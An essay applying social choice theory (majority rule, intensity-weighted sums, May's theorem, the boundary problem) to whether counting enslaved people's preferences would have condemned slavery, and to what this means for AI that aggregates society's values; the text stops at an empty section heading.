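# Would counting enslaved people's preferences have condemned slavery? Majority rule, intensity-weighted rules and the choice for AI

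## The question and the three choices behind any count

People who defend historical slaveholders often say that everyone accepted slavery at the time, and that later generations should judge the slaveholders accordingly. A common reply is that the enslaved never accepted it. This reply implies that slavery looked acceptable because the people it harmed most were not counted. Social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision, offers a way to check that claim. The answer also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because several researchers have proposed building AI that acts on the combined wishes of a society, or of all humanity. Such an AI would be a *value aggregator*, meaning a procedure, or an AI using one, that turns many people's preferences or values into one verdict to act on. If a value aggregator would have endorsed slavery in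 a slaveholding society, minorities have good reason to fear it now.

The exchange turns up in many places. Tales of Times Forgotten's *Should We Judge Historical Figures by Contemporary Standards?* (2019) objects that the defence that owning people was acceptable back then ignores what enslaved people thought. Butterflies and Wheels' *Slavery gets all but erased*, a blog post on how American schools teach the subject, quotes a speaker named Akiboh, who says that acceptance among white people "does not mean it was accepted by everybody", since everybody includes the enslaved. Patheos' *Are we really doing this again/still/forever?* applies the point to Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian whose defenders call him a man of his time, as was Joseph, a man he enslaved. Similar wording appears in AI ethics. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*,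 warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality because history holds many serious injustices "considered acceptable by the people at the time". His warning is sound, but Akiboh's objection applies to his phrase "the people", since the people at the time included those who suffered the injustices.

The reply is plainly right that not everybody accepted slavery, because a single dissenter is enough to make that true. People often take it to mean something stronger, that an honest count including the enslaved would have gone against slavery. That does not follow, and whether it is true depends on how the count works.

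### A community of one hundred

Suppose a community has 100 people, 13 of them enslaved and 87 free. Every free person mildly prefers that slavery continue, and every enslaved person badly wants it to end. The enslaved share of real slaveholding societies varied widely around 13 percent.

Under *majority rule*, each person counts once, and the option that more than half prefer wins. Slavery wins by 87 to 0 if only the free vote and by 87 to 13 if all 100 vote, so including the enslaved does not change the result. To end slavery under this rule, 38 of the free would have to side with the 13 enslaved, making a majority of 51.

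Majority rule uses only people's *rankings*, the order in which they put the options. It ignores *intensity*, which is how much a person gains or loses by one option rather than another. The *utilitarian sum* includes intensity by adding up everyone's gains and losses and picking the option with the highest total. Suppose each of 87 free people gains one unit from slavery and each of 13 enslaved people loses ten. The total is 87 minus 130, or −43, so slavery loses. If each enslaved person loses five units instead, the total is 87 minus 65, or +22, and slavery wins even though the enslaved are counted.

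| Rule | Free people only | All 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 87 to 0 for slavery | 87 to 13 for slavery |
| Utilitarian sum, each enslaved person losing 5 | +87, slavery continues | +22, slavery continues |
| Utilitarian sum, each enslaved person losing 10 | +87, slavery continues | −43, slavery ends |

The total turns against slavery once each enslaved person's loss exceeds 87 divided by 13, or about 6.7 units. Almost anyone would say that an enslaved person loses far more than seven times what a free neighbour mildly gains, and that is surely right. But it is an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgment that one person's gain or loss is larger or smaller than another's, and it cannot be derived from the arithmetic. If someone insists that the free people's units should count double, the total becomes 174 minus 130, or +44, and the rule favours slavery again, although nobody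 in the community has changed their mind.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

The toy case relied on assumptions about who was counted, what the numbers recorded, and how to combine them. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) argued that anyone who builds an AI to follow society's values has to settle all of these questions, which he sorted into three choices.

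*Standing* means being among those whose preferences the procedure counts. The reply about slavery is aimed at this choice. Standing makes no difference to a majority vote in the community of 100, but elsewhere it can decide the outcome. Baum mentions apartheid South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the black majority. He also raises harder cases than adult humans, including children (about a quarter of humanity is under 15), future generations, animals and AI systems themselves. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, observes that even if everyone now alive has standing, past killings still affect the count. Indigenous peoples are a small minority in the Americas today partly because of genocide, so counting only the living gives their values less weight than they would otherwise have had.

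*Measurement* is how the procedure finds out each counted person's preferences. It might hold a vote, run a survey, watch what people do or buy, or even scan their brains, and these methods can disagree. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The yearly rates ran from −6%, which means valuing the future above the present, to infinity, which means not valuing the future at all, and he attributes much of that spread to differences in method. For slavery, the wording of the question may matter even more. In *What, to the Slave, Is the Fourth of July?*, a speech he gave in 1852 after his own escape from slavery, Frederick Douglass said that every man knows slavery "is wrong for him", and that includes the slaveholder. If Douglass was right, all 100 people would answer no to "Would you accept being enslaved?", even if the same people, asked "Should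 slavery continue?" on the same day, answered yes by 87 to 13.

*Aggregation* is the step that combines preferences, and an *aggregation rule* specifies how to combine them. Majority rule and the utilitarian sum are two of many such rules. Baum looks beyond rankings because of a puzzle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so the group has no stable favourite. Information about the intensity of preferences can resolve this cycle. A choice between keeping and ending slavery has only two options, so no cycle can arise. Intensity matters there because a majority vote gives a mild preference for cheap labour the same weight as a desperate wish to be free. Baum warns that a strict one-person-one-vote rule permits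 a "tyranny of the majority", and the 87 to 13 vote is a clear example.

To count intensity, someone has to measure how strongly people hold their preferences and compare that strength between them. Baum adds that many people hold "protected" values, which they refuse to trade against anything. A slaveholder might regard his property as sacred in this way, and an enslaved man might regard his freedom the same way. A naive measurement would record infinite strength on both sides, and the sum would be undefined. The designer can cap everyone's strength at some finite level, but that misdescribes what both men believe, and the level of the cap may decide who wins.

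### Why the AI cannot make these choices for its designers

Baum lists several reasons why designers want AI to follow society's values. Some think it unfair to impose their own ethics on everyone else, some would rather not do ethics at all, and others expect a crowd to be wiser than any one person. All of them might be tempted to hand over the three choices as well, by telling the AI to find out what people want and letting those wishes settle who counts and how.

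Baum objects that the AI needs answers to all three questions before it can find out what people want on any issue. Democracies face the same problem when they vote on who gets to vote. Women in the United States first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. In the 2024 paper, Baum calls it circular to derive the three choices from society's combined values, since the choices determine what those combined values are.

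In the community of 100, the result depends on the starting answer. If the AI asks only the 87 whether the enslaved should have standing, they may well say no, but asking all 100 already gives the 13 the standing in dispute. Or suppose that everyone has standing, that an enslaved person loses ten units by slavery, and that the community must choose between majority rule and the utilitarian sum, knowing where each leads. If they choose by majority vote, the 87 pick majority rule and slavery continues. If they choose by adding up gains and losses, the losses of the 13 outweigh the gains of the 87, so the community adopts the utilitarian sum and slavery ends. Using either rule to choose between the two selects that same rule, so consulting the community further cannot settle which one to use.

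Baum and Slavkovik (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (this is Kevin Baum, a different researcher). They argue that collecting people's judgments only moves the moral decisions elsewhere, often to where they are harder to see. They apply this argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI on people's judgments of which of its outputs is better. Developers seldom describe RLHF as collective decision-making, but they still choose whose judgments to collect and how to combine them.

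Seth Baum also suggests that this strengthens the case for giving an AI a fixed ethical view from the start. That conclusion is less secure, because a designer who gives all 100 people standing without knowing how they will answer imposes less on them than a designer who writes in the answer. Baum allows that following society's values can reduce how much designers impose, though it cannot eliminate it.

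The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should work out what human beings would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. The AI should then act where those wishes agree, with some allowance for how strongly people hold them. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to catch moral errors that nobody has yet noticed, and his model of such an error was slavery, which once seemed "normal and harmless". He also imagined the America of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, with many whites horrified to find abolition imposed on every state. An obvious test for CEV is therefore whether it would have arrived at abolition if run on the people of 1800. Akiboh's reply applies here too, since slavery did not seem harmless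 to the enslaved, who needed no extra knowledge or speed of thought to see what was wrong with it. An AI that gave them standing would have had their objection before it extrapolated anything. Yudkowsky does not claim to have escaped the designer's problem. He grants that the programmers choose where the process starts, and that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

### What the slavery case tests

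Slavery is wrong. Arguments about "the standards of the time" tend to confuse how wrong an act was with how much blame a person deserves for it. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias, writing on the website AskPhilosophers, says people raised in a racist society may deserve less blame for their racism, but it is a mistake to infer that the racism was less wrong. How much blame a given slaveholder deserves has no bearing on how a value aggregator should work. Because we know the right answer about slavery, we can use the case to test an aggregator, as engineers use a reference weight to check a scale, and reject any rule that approves slavery.

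Using slavery to test ways of counting preferences means holding at least one moral conviction that no vote could overturn, and judging procedures by it. Someone who values fair procedure above everything else may object that if the point of counting is that nobody's ethics should rule in advance, it is cheating to reject a count because its result offends. Baum, discussing the hope that crowds are wise, points out that saying a crowd gives *better* results requires a standard of better that did not come from the crowd. Relying on such a standard seems a small concession compared with saying that 87 people who mildly favour owning 13 others have thereby made it right.

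The test is also fairly easy to pass. A rule that gave standing only to the enslaved would pass, but it would be a bad way to run a society. And a rule can pass by luck. In the community of 100, the utilitarian sum comes out against slavery if each enslaved person loses ten units and in favor of it if each loses five, so the result is only as reliable as the evidence about what enslaved people wanted and how much they lost.

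## What enslaved people wanted, and how it could be known

The example of the community of one hundred assumes that the 13 enslaved people badly wanted slavery to end. A real value aggregator would have to find out what people want, by asking them or by watching what they do, and it could easily get the wrong answer. Much would depend on what it is designed to record.

### Interest, opinion and answer

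A count might measure how much better off each enslaved person would be if free. It might instead record whether they think anybody should own anybody, or what they would say if someone with power over them asked.

Enslaved people's desire for their own freedom, their views on slavery, their decisions about escape and what they told others could easily differ. A woman from a society that routinely enslaved war captives could long for her own release and see nothing odd in owning a captive herself. A man could hate slavery everywhere and still turn down a chance to run because his children would stay behind. Either of them might tell a visitor that they had a kind master and no complaints, since a frank answer could get them whipped or sold.

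The rules need different items from this list. The utilitarian sum adds gains and losses, so it needs people's interests. A vote on whether slavery should continue collects opinions about the institution. A survey collects answers, which may not be what its designer hoped to measure. Douglass was talking about interests when he said that every man knows slavery is wrong for him, and a ballot on abolition could still have gone another way.

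### Evidence that people wanted their own freedom

Escapes are the most obvious evidence, but the official figures are tiny. US census takers, relying on owners' statements, recorded 1,011 escaped slaves still at large in 1850 and 803 in 1860, according to *Fugitives from Injustice*, Bolton's (2006) study of runaways in Arkansas. The 1860 figure is about one in 5,000 of the roughly four million people then enslaved. Wilbur Siebert objected in *Underground Railroad* (1898) that these figures were lower than even the most moderate Southern estimates. The historians John Hope Franklin and Loren Schweninger, quoted by House Divided, thought that perhaps one or two thousand people a year reached the North after 1830.

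Many more left for a while and stayed in the South. Franklin and Schweninger put the number at 50,000 a year by 1860, while Dickinson College's *Statistical Gateway* (2015) gives 100,000 temporary escapes a year. If nobody ran twice in a year, that would be between one enslaved person in 80 and one in 40. Some went to see a wife or a child, some were avoiding punishment, and some stayed in the woods until the owner offered better terms, so a temporary escape is not clear evidence that someone wanted freedom.

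Staying is even harder to interpret. Suppose a man values life in slavery at 0, freedom at 100, and recapture with its punishment at −20. If he has a one in ten chance of getting away, running is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8, and he stays. If the chance rises to one in five, running is worth 20 − 16 = +4, and he goes, though he wants freedom exactly as much as before. The true penalty was often worse than the −20 assumed here. Hornbeck and Logan (2025) note in *One Giant Leap* that most attempts failed and that the family suffered for them too.

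The same reasoning applies to revolts, with the added difficulty that a rebel risks his life for a benefit everyone shares. Herbert Aptheker counted about 250 revolts and conspiracies in the United States. According to the encyclopedia entry *Slave Rebellions*, he included only those that involved at least ten people, aimed at freedom, and that contemporaries treated as sedition. C. Vann Woodward, arguing with Aptheker over the figure in 1988, cited Peter Kolchin's judgment that most were minor incidents. Nobody can settle the number, partly because owners hid uprisings when they could. Slavery and Remembrance estimates that about one slave ship in ten met some form of African resistance. Traders doubled their crews in response. The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery* reports an estimate that resistance spared some 600,000 people from being shipped to America in the long eighteenth century,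 mainly by making the trade more expensive.

Eugene Genovese (1979), in *From Rebellion to Revolution*, argued that American slaves seldom revolted because the odds were against them. Slaves in the Old South mostly lived on small holdings, among an armed white majority backed by the federal army, and they came to regard revolt as suicide. "In no sense did that decision imply acceptance of slavery," he wrote. When captives on ships in the domestic slave trade saw a real chance of success, some rebelled and steered for Haiti. The theory does not fit everywhere. Winthrop Jordan, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books in 1980, noted that slaves in the Sea Islands and low country of South Carolina and Georgia outnumbered whites about nine to one, yet only one major revolt occurred there in nearly two hundred years.

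Some enslaved people bought their own freedom. Hornbeck and Logan cite evidence that enslaved people would pay more than their market price for freedom, but few had the chance. An owner could refuse to sell, and almost nobody would lend to an enslaved person against future wages. The number of purchases therefore mostly reflects how many people could find the money and a willing seller.

The Civil War then gave many enslaved people a better chance of getting free, all at once. Nearly 200,000 Black men served in the Union army and navy, most of them former slaves, according to the Freedmen and Southern Society Project's *Freedom's Soldiers*. A table on Zooniverse, a site where volunteers transcribe soldiers' records, compares army recruits with the number of Black men aged 15 to 49. Recruits came to 13.6 percent of that group across the slave states, 44.1 percent in Kentucky and 0.1 percent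 in Texas. The gap between Kentucky and Texas mainly reflects opportunity. The Union army barely reached Black Texans, whereas in Kentucky enlisting was for a time the surest legal way out of slavery. The figures are also an imperfect measure of the desire for freedom because they include men who were already free, leave out women, and count some recruits who joined for the pay or under pressure from recruiters. Still, so many men enlisted so soon after they could that it is hard to believe enslaved people had been content.

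People who had lived under slavery also described it in their own words. In the 1930s the Federal Writers' Project, a government relief programme for writers, interviewed more than 2,000 of them. Hornbeck and Logan cite a study that found many saying they would rather die than return to slavery. However, the interviews took place some seventy years after emancipation, and most of those interviewed had been children when they were freed.

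These sources have different weaknesses, but they all agree that enslaved people in general wanted their own freedom. That conclusion is about as secure as any claim about the wishes of millions of dead people can be.

### Freedom for oneself and abolition for everyone

What enslaved people thought of slavery as an institution is less certain. The Jamaican Maroons are a difficult case. They were communities of runaways and their descendants who fought the British from the island's mountains for decades. In March 1739 their western leader, Cudjoe, made peace. The treaty, which the University of New Brunswick has transcribed, promised him and his followers "a perfect state of freedom and liberty" and 1,500 acres. In return, Cudjoe agreed to "take, kill, suppress or destroy" other rebels throughout the island and to send back future runaways. The Assembly set a reward of ten shillings for each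 runaway returned.

Sivapragasam (2018) reports in *After the Treaties* that the governor at first refused to free those of Cudjoe's people who had run from masters. Cudjoe held out until he won their freedom, but he sought nothing similar for the eastern Maroons. The eastern Maroons' treaty, a year later, obliged them to hand over anyone who had joined them in the previous three years. Perkins (2023) reports in *Maroons and slavery* that later colonial records list slaveholders inside Maroon communities. Not all Maroons agreed with the bargain. Some rose against the treaties in the 1740s and 1750s, and Sivapragasam found that although Maroons put down revolts effectively, they were often poor at catching runaways. A treaty signed to end a war is also weak evidence of what anyone would have chosen freely. Even so, the Maroons had taken great risks to escape slavery, and their leaders accepted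 its continuation for others.

There are similar cases elsewhere. Genovese describes Palmares, a large state of runaway slaves in seventeenth-century Brazil, whose people welcomed those who fled to them but enslaved those they had to take from the plantations by force. In Surinam in 1772, about 300 enslaved men accepted freedom in exchange for fighting rebel slaves. Roman freedmen commonly owned slaves, and Pliny the Elder mentions one, Gaius Caecilius Isidorus, who left 4,116 slaves in his will. In French Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, free people of colour held a substantial share of the colony's slaves. Toussaint Louverture, who later led the army that ended slavery in the colony, was born a slave there and was free by 1776. He owned at least one man and rented a coffee estate with about a dozen enslaved workers.

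Historians disagree about what earlier rebels wanted. Genovese argued that before the late eighteenth century they mostly wanted to escape slavery and rebuild something like the African societies they had lost, and that revolts decisively turned against slavery as a system only with the Haitian Revolution. Cedric Robinson, in a reply that Bruno's *Transforming Rebellion into Revolution* (2021) discusses alongside Genovese's book, saw the runaway communities as already revolutionary, with a tradition of their own that owed little to Europe. Jordan thought Genovese had oversimplified, since many rebels were unclear about their aims and quarrelled over leadership and methods. Vincent Brown's account of Tacky's Revolt, the Jamaican rising of 1760, supports Jordan. According to the summary in Reason's *Tacky's Revolt* (2021), the rebels fought their owners, the Maroons and one another, partly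 over conflicts they had brought from Africa. Orlando Patterson, in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), a comparison of 66 slaveholding societies, added that masters used the hope of release to get work and loyalty, so a slave's wish for freedom could help keep slavery going.

There is also evidence on the other side. In 1779 twenty enslaved men in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, petitioned the legislature for laws to restore their liberty, and asked that the name of slave be heard no more in the land. They had good reason to choose words that would appeal to revolutionaries, but they asked for more than their own release. Genovese himself reports that slaves rose on Tortola in 1790, in Barbados in 1816 and in Jamaica in 1831 because they believed London had abolished slavery and their masters were hiding the news.

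It is safest to assume that enslaved people's opinions of slavery as an institution varied, and that most of their opinions from before the 1790s can't be recovered. How much this matters depends on the rule used to count preferences. Suppose three of the 13 enslaved people want their own freedom but would let slavery stand. The vote against abolition then grows from 87–13 to 90–10. If each enslaved person loses ten units, the utilitarian sum stays at −43, because those three lose as much by being enslaved as the other ten do.

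### Whether oppression shrinks what people want

Asking people about their interests can also give a distorted measure of them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described *adaptive preferences*: people come to want less because they can get less, as the fox decides that the grapes out of his reach are sour. Elster asked why the satisfaction of wants should settle what is just when injustice may have shaped those wants. Amartya Sen made a similar objection to judging welfare by reported satisfaction. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, against 2.5 percent of widows. Sen attributed the difference to the widows having learned to expect little, rather than to better health.

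If slavery did the same to its victims, it would seriously distort a count. Suppose the 13 really lose ten units each but have learned to feel or report a loss of only five. The sum then moves from −43 to +22, which favors slavery, even though everyone has standing and has answered.

Genovese's earlier work leaned somewhat towards this view. The Brooklyn Rail (2012) says he saw planter rule as a mixture of coercion and consent, and notes that critics doubted how much consent there could have been. Bruno sides with one of them, Walter Johnson, who attributed the scarcity of revolts to the imbalance of power. Patterson wrote more bluntly that he knew of no evidence that any group of slaves had ever adopted their masters' low view of them.

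Much of what looks like adaptation was probably concealment. In 1937 Susan Hamlin, who was about a hundred and lived in Charleston, spoke to two interviewers from the Federal Writers' Project. She told the white interviewer, whom she seems to have mistaken for a welfare worker, that her owner had been good to his slaves, but she told the Black interviewer about whippings that the other slaves had to watch. James Scott, in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), called what people say in front of the powerful a "public transcript" and what they say out of earshot a "hidden transcript". He argued that observers who see only the public transcript will keep mistaking caution for consent.

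The rush to Union lines does not show whether enslaved people had wanted freedom all along, because Elster expected adapted wants to revive once the options came back. Revolts and escapes against terrible odds are better evidence that they had, since a person who had stopped wanting freedom would not have risked death to get it. Some people may well have adapted, and others may have hidden what they felt. In both cases, an answer given under slavery is likely to understate the loss, and anyone who takes it at face value will err in the slaveholder's favour.

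The remedy is open to abuse, however, because anyone can try to overrule what people say they want by claiming that their circumstances warped it. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana physician, claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a disease, which he named drapetomania, and so treated the clearest evidence of what they wanted as a symptom.

### Letting someone else answer

Cartwright was acting as a self-appointed proxy. Baum defines measurement by proxy as having someone available describe the views of someone who is not, and he asks who should hold the proxy. He has in mind future generations and other beings that cannot speak for themselves. Enslaved people could speak for themselves, but slaveholders claimed to speak for them anyway. Soon after Nat Turner's revolt in Virginia in 1831, a member of the state's legislature declared the slaves "a contented, peaceful and harmless"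 population. Jordan remarks that this would have startled slaveholders a generation earlier, since the idea of the docile slave arrived late. Genovese saw that a regime making such claims first frightens people into quiet and then offers the quiet as proof that they are happy. Slaveholders' heavy spending on patrols is better evidence of what they believed.

The three-fifths clause of the US Constitution made a proxy of this kind into law. It gave each state seats in the House of Representatives according to its free population plus three-fifths of its enslaved population. The enslaved could not vote, so their owners and other free voters filled the extra seats. If a share *p* of a state's people is enslaved, each free resident counts towards representation as

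1 + 0.6 × *p* / (1 − *p*)

persons. In the community of 100 that comes to about 1.09. South Carolina in 1860 had roughly 301,000 free people and 402,000 enslaved, which gives 1.8.

The three-fifths clause harmed enslaved people because the fraction was too high, though people often take its insult to be that it valued a slave at three-fifths of a person. At the Constitutional Convention, some delegates from slaveholding states wanted to count the enslaved in full, which would have raised South Carolina's figure to about 2.3, while some northern delegates wanted to leave them out. Leaving them out would have been better for enslaved people, because each one counted gave slaveholders more political power. The designer of an AI system can likewise truthfully report that it includes everyone, yet the system can be worse for a minority than one that ignores it, if somebody else supplies the minority's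 answers.

### Whose words survive

An aggregator that learned people's preferences from written text would have the same problem, even if nobody intended it. Slaveholders ran newspapers, wrote laws and kept plantation accounts. Most enslaved people could not write, and several states made it a crime to teach them. Those who did publish had usually escaped first, so the best-known narratives come from a small and unusual group. Suppose that in the community of 100 each free person leaves ten pages, one of the 13 enslaved people escapes and publishes fifty, and the other twelve leave nothing. Then only about 5 percent of the text comes from the enslaved 13 percent of the community, and it all records one person's opinion.

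Archival evidence is also selective. *The Moment of Freedom* (Southern Exposure, 1982) reports that historians compiling a documentary history of emancipation picked more than 40,000 items from the National Archives, perhaps 2 percent of what they had examined. Many of those papers exist because the Civil War brought enslaved people into contact with federal officials who kept files, whereas no comparable office was recording what enslaved people said in 1820.

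Hostile sources can help if their writers had a reason to be accurate. Bolton relied heavily on newspaper notices of runaways, many of which owners had paid for. The notices missed most short absences, because people often came back, or slave-catchers found them, before the owner had placed one. But an owner who wanted a man returned had to describe him accurately, and the notices describe runaways as far more skilled and intelligent than slavery's defenders admitted in their speeches.

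## Majority rule: when the enslaved win or lose the vote

No slaveholding state in America ever held a vote on slavery that included the people enslaved there, so predicting the result of one requires assumptions. The natural starting assumption, and the most favourable to abolition, is that every enslaved person would have voted for it, though some might not have. The result then depends on how many people were enslaved and how many free people would have voted with them.

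### How many free votes abolition needed

Let *p* be the enslaved share of the population and *a* the share of free people who favour abolition. The enslaved cast a fraction *p* of all the votes. Free people cast the other 1 − *p*, and a share *a* of them vote the same way. Abolition therefore wins when

*p* + (1 − *p*)*a* > 1/2

Rearranging gives the share of free people that abolition needs:

*a* > (1/2 − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

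In the community of 100, the right-hand side is 0.37/0.87, or about 42.5 percent, which is why abolition needed 38 of the 87 free people.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *United States* (2002), a table of census totals going back to 1790, puts the 1860 population at 31,443,321, of whom 3,953,760 were enslaved. That makes *p* 12.6 percent, so abolition would have needed the support of about 43 percent of free people. In the fifteen slave states and the District of Columbia combined, *p* was 32 percent, and abolition would have needed 26 percent of free people. The enslaved were a majority in two states, South Carolina and Mississippi. In Mississippi, the 1860 United States census counted 436,631 enslaved people in a population of 791,305.

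| Electorate | Enslaved share | Share of free people needed |
|---|---|---|
| Jamaica, early 1830s | about 84% | none |
| South Carolina, 1860 | 57% | none |
| Mississippi, 1860 | 55% | none |
| Alabama, 1860 | 45% | 9% |
| All slave states, 1860 | 32% | 26% |
| Virginia, 1860 | 31% | 28% |
| United States, 1860 | 12.6% | 43% |
| Jamaica and Great Britain together, early 1830s | about 2% | 49% |
| Delaware, 1860 | 1.6% | 49% |

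Small minorities gain little from having the vote. When the enslaved are few, each percentage point increase in their share of the population lowers the share of free people whose support they need by only about half a point. When they are close to half the population, the same increase lowers it by about two points. In the United States, the enslaved population grew more than fivefold between 1790 and 1860, but the free population grew faster. The enslaved share, *p*, therefore fell from 17.8 to 12.6 percent, and the free support they needed rose from 39 to 43 percent.

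Some free people were Black, and in some places their votes could have mattered a good deal. Maryland had almost the same enslaved share as the whole country, but it also had nearly as many free Black residents as enslaved ones. If everyone in both groups had voted for abolition, it would have needed the support of only 33 percent of white Marylanders. In the country as a whole, free Black people were less than 2 percent of the free population, so under the same assumption abolition would still have needed the support of 42 percent of white people.

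The enslaved majorities in South Carolina and Mississippi were also less secure than they look in the table. If no free person had voted for abolition, it would have needed the votes of 87 percent of enslaved people in South Carolina and 91 percent in Mississippi. That much support seems likely, but it isn't certain, because some Maroon leaders accepted slavery for others.

All these figures include children, who would not have voted, and leave out most American Indians. As the U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Census Statistics on Population Totals by Race, 1790 to 1990* explains, the census did not count those living in tribal society, and some of their nations held slaves too.

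### Where to draw the line round the electorate

Jamaica had roughly 310,000 enslaved people in a population of about 370,000, while Great Britain had a little over 16 million people. In a vote held only in Jamaica, the enslaved majority would have ended slavery. In a joint vote with Britain, they would have been about 2 percent of the electorate, and the outcome would have depended almost entirely on people who had never seen a sugar plantation.

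The same thing happens inside the United States. Suppose 30 percent of free people in every state favour abolition, and nobody changes their mind between votes. South Carolina abolishes slavery if it votes alone. The slave states voting together abolish it by about 52 to 48, but the whole country keeps it by 61 to 39.

Widening the electorate can also help the enslaved. Suppose abolition is favoured by 5 percent of free people in the slave states and 60 percent elsewhere. This regional divide is closer to the real one, though the levels of support are not. A vote across the slave states alone would keep slavery, with only about 36 percent for abolition, but a vote across the whole country would abolish it with 50.4 percent. A wider electorate also helped in Jamaica, where the island's assembly represented the planters and fought abolition, but the British Parliament imposed it in an act of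 1833.

Before a group can decide anything by vote, something has to determine who belongs to it. Political theorists call this the *boundary problem*. The lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people." Frederick Whelan, who named the problem in 1983, argued that democratic theory cannot resolve disputes over boundaries, because democracy is a method for group decisions and presupposes the group. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* quotes his argument as the most radical objection to any proposed solution. Arrhenius (2018) makes the related point in *The Democratic Boundary Problem* that a democratic method is not enough, because the group using it also has to be the right one.

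Majority rule cannot determine who should get a vote, even in principle. An aggregation rule applies to a fixed set of people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, so majority rule among two people is a different mathematical object from majority rule among three. Holding a vote on who should be included does not help, because that vote also needs a fixed set of voters. If everyone in South Carolina votes on whether the state should settle slavery by itself, the enslaved majority has every reason to vote yes, but if everyone in the United States votes on the same question, the result may well be no.

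Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, discusses three proposed principles for choosing the electorate. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects, which includes the enslaved but also English mill workers whose jobs depended on slave-grown cotton. The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone who has to obey the decision. Enslaved South Carolinians qualify, but the principle doesn't settle whether the state or the whole country should decide. The affinity principle gives a say to people who share a nationality, society or culture, and slaveholders could easily have used it to exclude the enslaved. The US Supreme Court did something similar in 1857, when it held in Dred Scott that Black Americans could not be citizens. Valentini concludes that none of the principles works as a general answer. The slavery case supports her, because the first two require including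 the enslaved but still allow electorates that would reach opposite verdicts.

### May's theorem

Suppose the electorate is fixed at the community of 100, and slavery wins by 87 to 13. Someone who dislikes the result might look for a fairer way of counting the same ballots. The mathematician Kenneth May showed that, on one plausible idea of fairness, there is none. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that when there are two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

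- The rule gives a definite result for every possible set of votes. A tie counts as a result.
- It treats voters alike, so swapping two people's ballots changes nothing. This is *anonymity*.
- It treats the options alike, so if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too. This is *neutrality*.
- It responds to votes. If an option is tied or winning and someone switches towards it, it wins. This is *positive responsiveness*.

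Hansen (2009) lays out the proof step by step in slides that share May's title, and it is short enough to apply to the community of 100. If the vote is 50 to 50 and the rule picks slavery, then under neutrality abolition must win when every ballot is reversed. But the reversed vote is still 50 to 50, and under anonymity it makes no difference who cast which ballot, so slavery must win again. This is a contradiction, so a 50 to 50 vote has to be a tie. If one person then switches from abolition to slavery, positive responsiveness breaks the tie and slavery wins by 51 to 49. Further switches to slavery cannot undo that, so slavery still wins when the vote reaches 87 to 13, after 37 switches in all.

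So any rule that keeps the 13 from losing by counting these ballots differently has to break one of the conditions. It could count each enslaved person's vote seven times, giving abolition 91 votes to 87. That breaks anonymity, and a designer who is free to do that could also give slaveholders extra votes. It could require a supermajority of 90 percent to keep slavery, which breaks neutrality. Somebody then has to choose which option to protect, and the South Carolina senator John C. Calhoun wanted vetoes that would protect slavery. It could require unanimity either way, which breaks positive responsiveness. A vote of 87 to 13 would then decide nothing, and the enslaved would presumably stay enslaved. Or it could exclude votes for slavery, but then it would no longer give a result for every possible set of votes.

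None of these departures is obviously wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the jury's presumption of innocence as a case where breaking neutrality may be justified, and a presumption that nobody may be owned seems at least as easy to defend.

The theorem also cannot show that majority rule is better than a rule that uses the intensity of preferences. May records each person as 1, 0 or −1, according to whether they prefer the first option, are indifferent, or prefer the second. This excludes intensity from the start, though none of the four conditions requires a rule to ignore it.

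Another common argument for majority rule, that everybody wins some votes and loses others, also fails here. The Rae–Taylor theorem formalizes this argument by showing that majority rule gives each person the best expected result if everyone is equally likely to prefer either option and has the same amount at stake. An enslaved woman was not equally likely to prefer slavery or abolition, and she had far more at stake than her neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that when stakes differ, weighting each vote by the voter's stake gives the highest total benefit.

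The other argument is Condorcet's jury theorem, the theorem that the majority of a large group is more likely to be right than one person. It assumes that each voter is right more often than not and judges independently of the others. If 87 free people each have a 60 percent chance of judging slavery correctly, their majority is right about 97 percent of the time, but this falls to about 3 percent if profit and upbringing cut each person's chance to 40 percent. They would not judge independently either, since they would read the same newspapers and profit from the same labour.

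May's theorem covers only two options, but Americans also argued about gradual emancipation, keeping slavery out of the western territories and sending freed people to Africa. Kenneth Arrow pointed out that with more options, many rules meet May's conditions. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) adds further conditions, including that a losing option should not spoil the chances of a better-liked one. It arrives at Minimax, which picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Minimax would not have helped the 13. An option that wins every head-to-head vote also wins under Minimax, so if the 87 prefer slavery to each alternative, slavery wins.

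### How free voters voted

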